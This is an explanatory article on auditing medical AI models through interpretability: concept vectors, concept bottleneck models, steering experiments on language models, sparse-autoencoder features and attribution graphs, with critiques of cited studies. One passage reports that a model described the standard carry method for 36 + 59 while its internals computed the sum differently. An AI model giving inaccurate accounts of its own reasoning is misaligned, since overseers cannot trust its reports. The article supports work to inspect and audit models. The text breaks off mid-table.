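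Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the vector many times, typically 500, against different random negatives, and discard the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. They also tested the method on networks trained on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They removed the captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched those measurements. Fifty people who saw heat maps from the same networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

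The researchers' medical example was a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At grade 4, the relevant clinical signs had high TCAV scores. At grade 1, the model was also sensitive to aneurysms that are more typical of grade 2, and it often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance at grade 1. She could connect a named medical sign with a known error, which would have been hard to do from a heat map of one eye. The researchers did not test whether reducing the model's sensitivity to aneurysms made the errors rarer.

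The choice of example images can undermine the method. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) took its examples from the kind of images the classifier handles rather than from general pictures of textures. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) compared each concept with 20 sets of negative examples. Even with such precautions, a vector may represent something other than the concept it is named after.

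In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise striped triangles, using artificial images of coloured shapes in which triangles tended to be red. The TCAV score for red was high, although the network classified every striped triangle in the test images correctly and so probably did not use colour. The vector for red also partly encoded "triangle".

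They then tried the method on a melanoma classifier, with 70 images for each dermatological concept. When they used random skin images as negatives, the probes for medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the negatives were images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. But vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any other vector. The probes for each pair of opposites had the same negatives, so both may have learned to detect visible blood vessels of any kind.

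Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though the irregular patterns had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. A dermatologist who saw only the scores would have had no reason to doubt them, so an audit should first examine the accuracy of each probe and the similarity between vectors. It should also cover several layers, because in this classifier a ruler in the picture appeared to raise the malignancy score at one layer and lower it at another.

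Collecting labelled images takes expert time. In *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) builds concept vectors from written descriptions instead and shows how engineers can use them to debug a chest X-ray classifier. A radiologist would still need some labelled films to check that a vector matches its description.

### Models that predict through named concepts

Engineers can also build the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named findings from the image and then calculates the diagnosis from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied this design to knee X-rays, using findings radiologists recorded for each knee, such as joint space narrowing. Some findings were too rare for the network to learn, and including them made its grading less accurate, so the researchers left them out. Rare findings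 can matter a great deal to a specialist, so specialists should ask which ones the developers dropped.

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, built a chest X-ray model around 17 concepts that a radiologist listed in about 20 minutes. Software then searched the written reports for phrases matching these concepts, ignoring negated ones such as "no nodule", and labeled the training X-rays accordingly. One network scores the concepts from an X-ray, and a decision tree turns those scores into a diagnosis through a sequence of yes-or-no tests.

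A radiologist rated the explanations for 60 films, 40 of them with cancer, on a scale from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The concept model's explanations received full marks for all the healthy films and most of the cancerous ones, while heat maps of an ordinary network mostly scored 0. The ratings measure plausibility, which gives an advantage to a model restricted to a radiologist's vocabulary. The paper also reports that the concept model was more accurate, but the figures are unreliable. F1 is calculated from precision and recall and should fall between them, yet the ordinary network's F1 of 0.740 is higher than both its precision (0.555) and its recall (0.731).

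The explanation consists of the two highest-scoring concepts, which are the findings the network detected most strongly, but the decision tree may have based its diagnosis on others. A radiologist who wants to know what produced the output needs to see the tree's path for that film. The concept step also explains nothing for cardiomegaly, because the only concept listed for it is "enlarged heart," which is what cardiomegaly means.

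Engineers can test whether a concept model uses a finding by removing the finding and running the final step again. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) did this for a system that grades osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4. When the researchers withheld the joint space measurements, the share of grade 4 knees that the system identified fell from 88% to 0%, and the share of grade 3 knees fell from 76% to 19%. The system depends on the joint space, as it should, because narrowing of that space defines the higher grades. It was much worse at grading bone spurs, with an AUC of only 0.69 on 75 test images for one site on the thigh bone.

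Such a test doesn't show how the system arrived at the finding. A chest X-ray model might predict "absent lung markings" because it detects a drain, then correctly infer a pneumothorax from that concept. The diagnosis would then rest on a sound reason that the model had reached through a shortcut. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work in which concept models sometimes predicted a concept from parts of the image far from the relevant object. The radiologist therefore needs to audit each concept score as if it were a diagnosis, for instance by erasing the drain from the image and checking whether the score for "absent lung markings" changes.

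### Diagnosis chapters in eleven language models

Most language models have no such built-in list of concepts, so testing whether a model uses a concept means intervening on its activations. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, did this for broad groups of diseases. They used the billing codes that professional coders had assigned to 8,617 hospital discharge summaries as labels. The codes came from ICD-9, an international classification of diseases, and they sorted each patient's main code into one of 17 ICD-9 chapters, such as diseases of the respiratory system. They tested eleven open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

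The chapters could be identified from the activations of every model. The best single features had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family, while ordinary probes reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models. However, the summaries included the discharge diagnosis, so a feature could score well partly by responding to the stated diagnosis. The features responded much less to a diagnosis alone than to a full summary. More convincingly, full summaries from a neighbouring chapter activated, on average, fewer than one of a chapter's ten best features.

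To test use, they asked each model to read a summary and choose the chapter from 17 lettered options. They built a direction for each chapter from the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguished its summaries from the rest. Just before the model answered, they added this direction to its activations at one layer and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter. They chose the best layer and strength on half of the summaries and measured the effect on the other half. Four controls tested other explanations for an improvement:

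| Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| A direction built after shuffling the chapter labels | The procedure produces helpful directions even without a real concept |
| The direction for a different chapter | Any push towards medical content helps |
| A random direction of the same size | Any disturbance of that size helps |
| The direction that most directly raises the answer letter | The chapter's direction merely favours a letter |

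In the five Qwen-family models, the correct chapter's direction raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.041 to 0.078. In Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, it rose from 0.376 to about 0.445. Subtracting the effect of random directions still left a clear effect in all five models.

The Gemma results were much weaker. The increases ranged from 0.001 to 0.019, and for two of the six models the 95% interval included zero. Subtracting the effect of random directions left no increase for Gemma-3-27B-it (0.000) or MedGemma-4B-it (−0.003). Two other Gemma models seem to do better after this adjustment (0.041 and 0.033), but mainly because random directions harmed their performance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all eleven models use the concepts. Their evidence supports this for the Qwen family but not for every Gemma model. MedGemma-4B-it's result may reflect a problem with the tool,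 because the sparse autoencoder came from the model's parent.

A medical coder would also notice that, from the seventh option onwards, the prompt printed in the paper pairs each chapter's name with the next chapter's code range. Codes 460–519 are respiratory diseases in ICD-9, for example, but the prompt labels them circulatory. If the models received this prompt, a pneumonia patient fitted one option by name and another by code. The mistake may exist only in the write-up, but the paper's table of chapters repeats it, and the counts in that table add up to 9,217 summaries instead of 8,617. Anyone relying on the exact effects should first check the labels in the researchers' files.

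The most useful result for an auditor is that a probe's high AUC at one layer does not show that changing the concept there would affect the answer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, probes could read the chapters about equally well at nearly every layer. But when the researchers varied the strength of the added direction, the probability of the correct letter changed by 0.283 at some layers and by only 0.022 at others. The paper's main text and appendix describe the position of the influential layers differently, so an auditor would have to repeat the search for any new model.

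II-Medical-8B, a medical version of a Qwen model, represented the correct chapter clearly but made little use of it when answering. It chose the same letter for about 98% of the summaries and was right 6.2% of the time, close to the 5.9% expected from guessing. Yet its activations separated the correct chapter from the others more clearly than those of any other model tested. Adding the direction for the correct chapter roughly doubled the probability of the correct letter, from 0.062 to 0.135. An expert who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model could not distinguish heart disease from a skin disorder, and the probe results alone would have led the expert to expect good performance.

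When the researchers kept the correct direction active while three models wrote free-text diagnoses, the number of correct diagnoses rose by only 1.1 to 2.3 per hundred. For one model, the increase could easily have been due to chance.

### Comparing activations with clinicians' preferences

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether activations could predict which answers clinicians prefer. They had Qwen3.5-27B answer questions about orthopaedic problems with no assigned role, as a specialist in the relevant field, and as a specialist in another field. For each answer, they measured how strongly the direction for musculoskeletal disease was active while the model wrote, relative to the directions for the other chapters. Before anyone rated the answers, the researchers predicted that clinicians would prefer the answer with the stronger activation in each pair.

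A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student compared the answers without knowing which instruction had produced them. After the researchers excluded three cases, 38 remained. These had 228 judgments, including 34 ties. The prediction matched 56% of the other 194 judgments, which is consistent with guessing. It matched 66% in the half of the pairs with the larger differences in activation, and 76% (38 of 50) in the quarter with the largest.

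The 76% is weaker evidence than it appears. Each case contributed up to six judgments, three from each rater, so the 50 judgments are not independent. The raters also usually preferred answers written without a role to those written in one, and answers written as the relevant specialist to those written as the irrelevant one. A rule that ranked the answers in that order would have matched 65% of all the judgments, compared with 56% for the activations. The rule has an advantage, because no one could be sure of that order without seeing the ratings, whereas the researchers fixed their prediction in advance. Still, the activations did not clearly add information beyond which instruction the model had received.

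A rater's preference for an answer also doesn't establish that its reasoning is sound, and the two raters valued different things. For a question about how to raise a collapsed part of the shin bone's joint surface, the student chose one answer as the most useful description of the technique. The resident chose another because of technical flaws in the surgery described. A direction for musculoskeletal disease measures how much an answer concerns that field, not whether the surgery it describes is sound.

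## Reading learned features and the paths between them

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of features, called a dictionary, from the model's activations, so unlike a probe, it needs no list of concepts. The expert then has to work out what each feature responds to.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

The engineer first runs the model on many cases and stores the activations. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild each list of activations from a small number of active features. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, give the standard formulas in a study of a chest X-ray model:

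*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑₙ꜀(*x* − *b*ₚᵣₑ) + *b*ₑₙ꜀)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*ₚᵣₑ

Here *x* is the list of activations, *z* lists how active each feature is, and *x̂* is the rebuilt version of *x*. *W*ₑₙ꜀ and *W*_dec are tables of weights, *b*ₚᵣₑ and *b*ₑₙ꜀ are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this total as small as possible:

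*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the total activity of all the features, multiplied by λ, a number the engineer chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction less accurate.

This penalty affects which concepts get their own feature. Suppose a pneumothorax model has two activations, one tracking the chest drain and the other the edge of the collapsed lung, and a film produces the values 3 and 4. With a separate feature for each, the feature activities are 3 and 4, the reconstruction is exact and the penalty is 7λ. A single feature pointing in the direction (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs both activations exactly, with an activity of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature if drains and collapsed lungs usually appear together in the training films. A radiologist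 who searches the dictionary for a drain feature might then find none, even though the model tracks the two separately.

Some engineers limit the number of active features directly. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, keep only the strongest features for each text and set the rest to zero. Their main dictionary has 3,072 features, of which at most 64 are active at once.

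### What a feature page shows

An expert usually sees a feature as a page showing its number, its label, and the texts or images that activate it most strongly. For example, feature 2177 in Bouchacourt and Brison's dictionary is labeled "bone", and its strongest examples include a passage on engineering bone tissue and a question about the cells in bone grafts. A language model wrote the label after reading five passages and five questions that strongly activated the feature, and two passages that did not activate it.

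Some pages also list the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found some features that were easier to label from this list than from the texts that activated them. One group of these features made the model more likely to name a capital city.

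The top examples can make a feature look more specific than it is. A feature might respond strongly to bone grafts and weakly to any kind of surgery, but the top examples would show only the grafts. The expert should therefore also ask for a random sample of examples that activate the feature weakly.

### Testing a label on unseen cases

A label is a prediction about which new cases will activate the feature. To test it, the engineer selects passages that played no part in writing the label and hides the feature's activity. The expert reads the label, predicts for each passage whether the feature will be active, and then compares the predictions with the measurements. The most informative passages are near misses, which share the words of the label but not its meaning, or the meaning but not the words. For the label "bone", an orthopaedic surgeon might choose these:

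| Unseen passage | Prediction from the label | What a wrong prediction would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A scaffold for regrowing bone | Active | The label is wrong |
| A fractured femur, described without the word "bone" | Active | The feature needs the word |
| A bone-marrow transplant for leukaemia | Inactive | The feature responds to the word |
| Repair of torn knee cartilage | Inactive | The feature covers tissue repair in general |

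A feature's label can be right even when the feature is active in a surprising context. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was also active in citations of scientific papers. In one citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its first volume was 1959, so the model could add the two to get the year of publication, 1995. Experts who find a feature active where its label doesn't seem to apply should look for a reason like this before they reject the label.

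Bouchacourt and Brison tested labels with five medical experts. Each expert read a feature's description and a passage, then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes) whether the feature would be active. The test paired 30 features with 30 passages, half of which activated their feature. The experts' averaged ratings classified 27 of the 30 pairs correctly, with an AUC of 0.92. In all three errors, the experts expected an active feature to be inactive, so those descriptions may have been too narrow.

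The result shows that physicians can use such labels, but several choices made the test easier than an audit would be. The researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. In their main dictionary, about 2,400 features had enough examples to score, so 60 would be roughly the top 2.5%. A passage counted as active only if the feature was among the passage's 20 strongest, and as inactive only if the feature did not activate at all, so the test excluded weak activity. The paper gives no other description of the inactive passages, so they may have been unrelated to the label. In the acknowledgements, the researchers also thank five clinicians who work with their company, Doctolib, for reviewing the interpretations.

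The sample was also small. A score of 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 73% and 98%, and roughly one passage per feature provides little evidence about any single label. An audit team should test the features its verdict depends on, with many passages for each.

Labels also need retesting on the hospital's own documents. When a language model made the same kind of prediction for every feature with enough examples, the correlation between its predictions and the features' actual activity was 0.44 on the collection that produced the labels, but between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other medical collections.

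### Features in a medical search engine

Bouchacourt and Brison built their dictionary for a system that searches medical literature. The system converts the question and every passage into lists of feature activities. It scores each passage by multiplying each feature's activity in the question by its activity in the passage and adding up the products, then ranks the passages by score. Each feature's contribution to the ranking is exact because the system ranks by the features themselves. The only parts open to doubt are the labels and the earlier step that turns text into numbers.

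In one example, the question was what laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking oral retinoids, and how often. The search ranked a passage about acne patients fourth, although it did not mention children. Four features account for 53% of that passage's score:

| Feature label | Activity in the question | Activity in the acne passage | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinoids | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.150 |
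| Laboratory | 0.183 | 0.306 | 0.056 |
| Surveillance | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0.050 |
| Infant health | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A paediatrician can see from this table that the search matched the drug and the tests but not the patient. The passage with the answer ranked twenty-third. It recommended testing blood fats and liver function every three months, but it didn't use the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", and the features for both were inactive.

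MedGemma, Google's medical language model, wrote the labels, and a second example shows why they need checking. For a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life, one of the features that favoured the correct passage was labelled "pandemic impact". The question doesn't mention a pandemic, so the label is probably too narrow, and the feature may respond to the impact of any illness. A physician who trusted the label would have reported pandemic impact as a reason for the correct result.

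### Features in a chest X-ray model

Renzulli and colleagues trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on MedCLIP, a model that matches chest X-rays with radiology reports. About 16 features were active for a typical X-ray, and 30% were never active. MedGemma labeled a feature based on the X-rays that most activated it. It then received a mix of X-rays that did and did not activate the feature, and had to pick out those that fit the label.

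The study lists 21 distinct labels that scored at least 70% on this test, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers found only two such labels among MedCLIP's 512 original activations, but the dictionary is 16 times as large, so it had many more chances to produce a high score. Their comparison of the whole distribution of scores is better evidence, and it also favoured the dictionary. No radiologist judged the features, and Renzulli and colleagues acknowledge that medical experts still need to validate them.

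A radiologist could have questioned several of these labels. The highest-scoring label, at 82%, combines severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air and air under the skin, which are not a single condition. Four of the 21 labels mention tubes, lines or an implanted device. One of these, for feature 283, describes a severe right-sided pneumothorax with "multiple lines/tubes in place". The feature could respond to collapsed lungs, to drains, or to the two together, as in the example with two activations. Testing it on films of an untreated pneumothorax, and of a drain in a lung that has re-expanded, would help distinguish these possibilities.

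Renzulli and colleagues cite studies that applied dictionaries to other kinds of medical image, to find biases in the data behind melanoma classifiers and to identify cell types in tissue slides.

### A feature linked to changed answers

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used a dictionary to investigate a fault in MedGemma 4B, which sometimes changed its answer about an X-ray when the question's wording changed. They collected 158 such flips and compared the model's features for the two wordings. Feature 3818, about halfway through the network, repeatedly showed one of the largest differences.

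To label the feature, the researchers asked about the same image in different ways. The feature's activity was between 280 and 386 for formal wordings, such as "Is there evidence of X?", and below 50 for wordings they considered casual, such as "Can you see X?". They then tried similar wordings. Activity was 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" but 68 for "Any evidence of X here?", so the feature was not just detecting the word "evidence". They concluded that it responds to formality.

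The paper's two lists of example wordings also fit a simpler label, "begins with 'Is'". Every question with a high value begins with that word, and no question with a low value does. "Does the radiograph demonstrate cardiomegaly?" is formal but begins with another word, so its value would help to decide between the labels. An outside reader who knows nothing about the network can spot this kind of alternative, which is a good reason to show experts the raw examples as well as the conclusion.

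The evidence that the feature affects the answers is stronger. When the researchers removed the change in feature 3818 from the model's activations for the new wording, the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" moved an average of 45% of the way back to its original value. The original answer returned in 23 of the 158 cases with a flip. The same operation made almost no difference in 158 cases without a flip. Setting the feature to zero for every question reduced the share of questions with a flip from 15.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Zeroing a control feature of similar strength left the share at 15.4%. Feature 3818 is therefore one of several causes of the flips.

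Rewriting every question in a single standard form reduced the share to 12.4%, with a smaller loss of accuracy, and required no access to the model's internals. The paper's other flip rates for this model and set of X-rays range from 4.8% to 18.2%, partly because it counts flips in different ways, so the relative changes are more informative than the absolute rates.

The evidence for the label comes from the researchers' prompt tests, not from a clinician's judgement. A radiologist might also have challenged some of the paraphrases, which a language model wrote. One pair replaces "pneumothorax" with "a collapsed lung", and another replaces "atelectasis" with "lung collapse". Pneumothorax and atelectasis are different conditions, since in atelectasis part of the lung can lose its air without any air leaking into the chest. If the everyday phrase is ambiguous, a model that changes its answer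 may be responding to a real difference in meaning.

### From features to an attribution graph

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. Lindsey and colleagues traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. To draw an attribution graph, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a replacement for the parts of the network that process information at each word, using 30 million features in place of the original units.
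2. For a given prompt, they copied from the original model the pattern of attention, which determines how information moves between words.
3. They added "error nodes" for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these, but their size shows how much is missing.
4. They calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output, and deleted the weak connections.
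5. They labelled the remaining features and grouped similar ones by hand.

The result describes the replacement model and only suggests how the original model works. The researchers estimate that they gained a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful examples.

Such a graph can contradict a model's explanation of how it reached an answer. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

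### Reading the pre-eclampsia graph

In the study's main medical example, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. When prompted to name one other symptom to ask about, the model answers "visual disturbances".

A physician would start with the graph's groups of features for clinical findings: pregnancy, pain in the upper right abdomen, headache, high blood pressure and liver abnormalities. All of them feed into a group for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt does not name. Pregnancy has by far the strongest influence, followed by blood pressure. That order makes clinical sense because high blood pressure in pregnancy is central to the condition, while headache and abdominal pain have many causes. The simplified graph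 has no group for nausea, so the physician could ask whether the model ignored it or the researchers removed it with the other weak connections.

The next features represent candidate diagnoses. Besides pre-eclampsia, they include disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which could also explain the pain and the liver results. A physician would want to see this alternative, because a model that represented only one diagnosis could not be choosing a question to distinguish between two.

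In the last step, the pre-eclampsia features activate features for signs of the condition, including visual problems and protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers. A physician would object to the second answer, because the prompt asked for a symptom and a patient cannot feel protein in her urine.

To test the path, the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features by setting them to minus two times their normal value. The five groups of features for associated signs fell to between 0% and 37% of their former activity, while the gallbladder features stayed at 98%. The model's output changed to a question about decreased appetite, with the explanation that this would help to confirm or rule out gallbladder disease, the other diagnosis in the graph. This change is good evidence that the pre-eclampsia features influenced the original answer.

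The change in the answer is more convincing than the changes inside the graph. The researchers' technique holds the earlier layers at fixed values, so some of the internal effects agree with the graph automatically. A value of minus two times normal is also far outside the feature's usual range. The physician could ask the engineer to suppress an unrelated group of features by the same amount and check that the question stays the same. Without access to the network, the physician could also change the blood pressure to 118/74 and see whether the model still asks about the patient's vision.

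Even a well-supported path does not show why the model produced this question. The model may have computed which symptom distinguishes pre-eclampsia from gallbladder disease, or it may have produced a symptom that often occurs with pre-eclampsia. Either process would produce an arrow from the diagnosis to visual problems. Lindsey and colleagues raise the same doubt about the model's response to a case of a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model produced a question about chest pain, which is a good way to distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery, but they could not tell whether it had compared the two conditions. The features for coronary disease received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt.

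Two other cases were easier to follow. When a patient had a sudden severe headache, features for bleeding around the brain led the model to ask about neck stiffness, although features for meningitis were also active with little clinical reason. When a feverish student had a stiff neck, the meningitis features led the model to ask about a rash. All of these are textbook cases, and the researchers warn that the example does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without human experts.

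### Features that follow the wording

Critics can argue that features reflect vocabulary and that experts supply the reasoning when they read the labels. Several results support this view. The features in the search engine responded to a passage that repeated the right words but not to one that gave the right answer. Zhang and Ashley's best single feature for reverse engineering could not reliably distinguish the possibility of reverse engineering from the act. Bouchacourt and Brison found that a list of a feature's most distinctive words predicted its activity as well as a written description did (correlations of 0.439 and 0.440). This last result does not settle the question, because texts about a medical concept share words, so a word list would also predict the activity of a feature that captured the concept.

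The pre-eclampsia features are some evidence that features can track more than words, since they were active when the word was absent and affected what the model asked next. But a feature can represent a diagnosis merely as a topic, without the model weighing any evidence for it. Auditors can use near misses to test whether a feature tracks more than words, and interventions to test whether the output depends on it. If a feature does follow wording, that can be what the audit needed to find. Feature 3818, for example, has no clinical meaning, so a radiologist should object to its effect on the diagnosis.

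### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Training a sparse autoencoder usually starts from random numbers, and many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations well, so two runs on the same model may produce different features. In the example with the drain and the edge of the lung, both dictionaries rebuilt the activations exactly. An expert who examined only one dictionary might therefore describe features that appeared by chance in that run. The features also depend on the engineer's settings. Renzulli and colleagues trained several dictionaries and chose the one whose features were most closely tied to single diagnostic labels, and a different criterion might have selected a different set.

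Sadanandan and Behzadan expect that another training run would give feature 3818 a different number but the same function, though they did not test this. An engineer could test it by training two more dictionaries from different starting points, running all three on the same questions, and looking for features across them whose activity rises and falls together. The team can be more confident in a feature's label if the feature recurs in the other dictionaries. A feature that does not recur may still mark a real distinction that the other dictionaries divided differently.

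This problem affects interventions less than labels. Removing feature 3818 changed MedGemma's activations and its answers, and that remains true even if no other dictionary contains the feature. A negative result is much less reliable. Four of the 21 labels for the chest X-ray model describe fluid around the right lung, so the model's information about that finding may be spread over several features. An engineer who removed just one of them and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use information about the fluid.

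### Several circuits for one answer

A circuit is a set of connected features that, according to an analysis, produces a particular behaviour. The same behaviour can have more than one circuit. Suppose that a model asks about vision if either of two features is active. The first responds to high blood pressure in pregnancy, and the second responds to phrases typical of examination questions about pre-eclampsia. In a textbook case both are active, so removing either one alone doesn't change the output, as with the two facts about the delayed proceedings. An engineer who keeps only the first feature and an engineer who keeps only the second will each have a circuit that reproduces the answer, but a physician would approve of only the first circuit.

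Real models do combine routes to an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found both a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct association between Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step path was strong enough to determine the answer, but the experiment did not show that the direct association was inactive. A graph can also be wrong because it includes an indirect connection that exists only in the replacement model and not in the original.

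Circuits that fit one case equally well often differ on others, so the team can test them on new cases. The physician can describe the pregnant patient in a terse ward note, which should deactivate the feature for exam-question phrasing, and can write an exam-style question about a pregnant woman with normal blood pressure. The engineer should also suppress both features together, because the answer should change if they are jointly responsible. If two circuits still fit every case the team can devise, the audit should report both, and the physician should decide whether it would be acceptable for the model to be using the less sound one.

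## Why raw internals are slow to read, and how far translation helps

A physician can follow the pre-eclampsia graph in a few minutes because specialists have already reduced it to a handful of labelled boxes. In an audit, someone would have to repeat that work for every case.

### What 60 graphs would cost

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind that graph. The team trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features, or nearly 600,000 per layer, for a small 18-layer language model. Only about a hundred features are active at any one token, but a case of 50 tokens would still have around 5,000 active features, and even a short prompt can have millions of connections between them.

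Software therefore prunes the graph by deleting the features and connections with the least influence on the output. The table shows the effect on one prompt, in which the model had to finish an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from features that a person can still examine, rather than from error nodes or deleted features.

| Pruning setting | Nodes left to read | Completeness |
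|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to read can leave out a lot. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) used a simple task in which a model must name the right one of two people mentioned in a sentence. Keeping only the 200 most influential feature occurrences for each prompt reproduced on average 43% of one small model's preference for the right name, and 55% of another's. They argue that people can no longer understand a circuit at around 400 features, though they did not test this with readers.

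Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the human effort at a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives a figure of one to two researcher-hours to annotate a graph fully. At three hours each, 60 cases would take a specialist 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks. The dermatologists who compared altered images of moles could do 60 pairs in about 90 minutes.

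Many of those hours would be spent on graphs that nobody can interpret. If graphs give useful insight for about a quarter of prompts, as in the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, only about 15 of the 60 would be readable. If none of those 15 shows a fault, the upper bound on the fault rate is 18%, compared with 5% for 60 cases without a fault. Even 18% is optimistic, because the patients whose prompts produce readable graphs are unlikely to be a random sample. Obtaining 60 readable graphs would take about 240 attempts and 720 hours.

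Real cases would probably take longer still, because a discharge summary has hundreds of words and each graph explains only one token of the output. A recommendation of several sentences would need several graphs.

Auditors can save time by drawing a single circuit for the whole task. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this by predicting each later feature from the earlier ones across many inputs and dropping the weak links. The method needs much less computation because it involves no interventions, but its links are statistical, so two features that both respond to pneumothorax could appear connected even if neither affects the other. A circuit for the whole task could also miss a route that the model uses only for asthmatics.

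### Why domain knowledge is not enough

A physician could join the work earlier, but medical knowledge speeds up only part of it. Features near the input usually respond to particular words and features near the output promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and to label one, a reader may have to combine the texts that activate it, the words it promotes and the features it connects to.

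The words around an active feature often don't explain why it is active. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*ADAG*, 2026) examined 128 of Llama 3.1 8B's own units in each layer and found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a unit's activity only in the first three layers. A cardiologist who sees activity on the word "failure" may have to read the whole note to find its source. Many other features have no medical content to recognise. Lindsey and colleagues found that a large fraction of the features active on a prompt do something obvious, such as registering that the prompt involves numbers.

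A feature's role also depends on the prompt. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to texts about law and government in Texas. The legal part was irrelevant to naming the state capital, but it might matter in a question about a Texan statute. Some features combine unrelated things. One in the graph for a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Others are narrower than a reader would expect. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature active for all twelve. A team that has labelled the features for one patient therefore cannot assume that the same labels will work for the next.

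The graph leaves out part of the computation because the method copies the original model's attention pattern without explaining it. This is a serious gap for multiple-choice questions, which are common in medical tests. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows option B when that option is correct. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. A physician examining the graph for an exam answer might likewise find that it omits the diagnosis.

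Error nodes can hide just as much. When a request had scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Ward notes full of abbreviations might cause a similar problem if such text was rare in the dictionary's training data. The graph also normally shows only active features, so it is a poor tool for finding out why a model did *not* consider meningitis. For reasons like these, Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a problem in a model using their method is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

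The arrows that do appear still need testing in the original model. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. That is high enough to help an engineer choose which arrows to test, but too low to replace the tests. Differences between the replacement and the original model also grow over successive layers, so longer paths are less reliable.

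### Labels written by a language model

Researchers have tried to save time by having language models write and test the labels, as in the medical search engine. In a common version, an explainer model writes the label, and a simulator model uses it to predict the feature's activity at each token of a text. The engineer then correlates these predictions with the actual activity.

A label can score well and still mislead a physician. Suppose a feature responds to any drug that prevents blood clots, but the explainer labels it "warfarin". The test texts contain 100 words, including nine mentions of warfarin and one of heparin. The feature is fully active on all ten drug names and inactive elsewhere. The simulator predicts activity only on the nine mentions of warfarin. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is 0.94, yet a physician who relied on the label would wrongly expect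 the feature to be inactive for patients on heparin.

Chen, He and Mesgarani use three separate measures, which help to locate such errors:

| Measure | Test | Result for the "warfarin" label |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes new texts from the label alone. Do they activate the feature? | Good |
| Responsiveness | Do real texts that fit the label consistently activate the feature? | Good |
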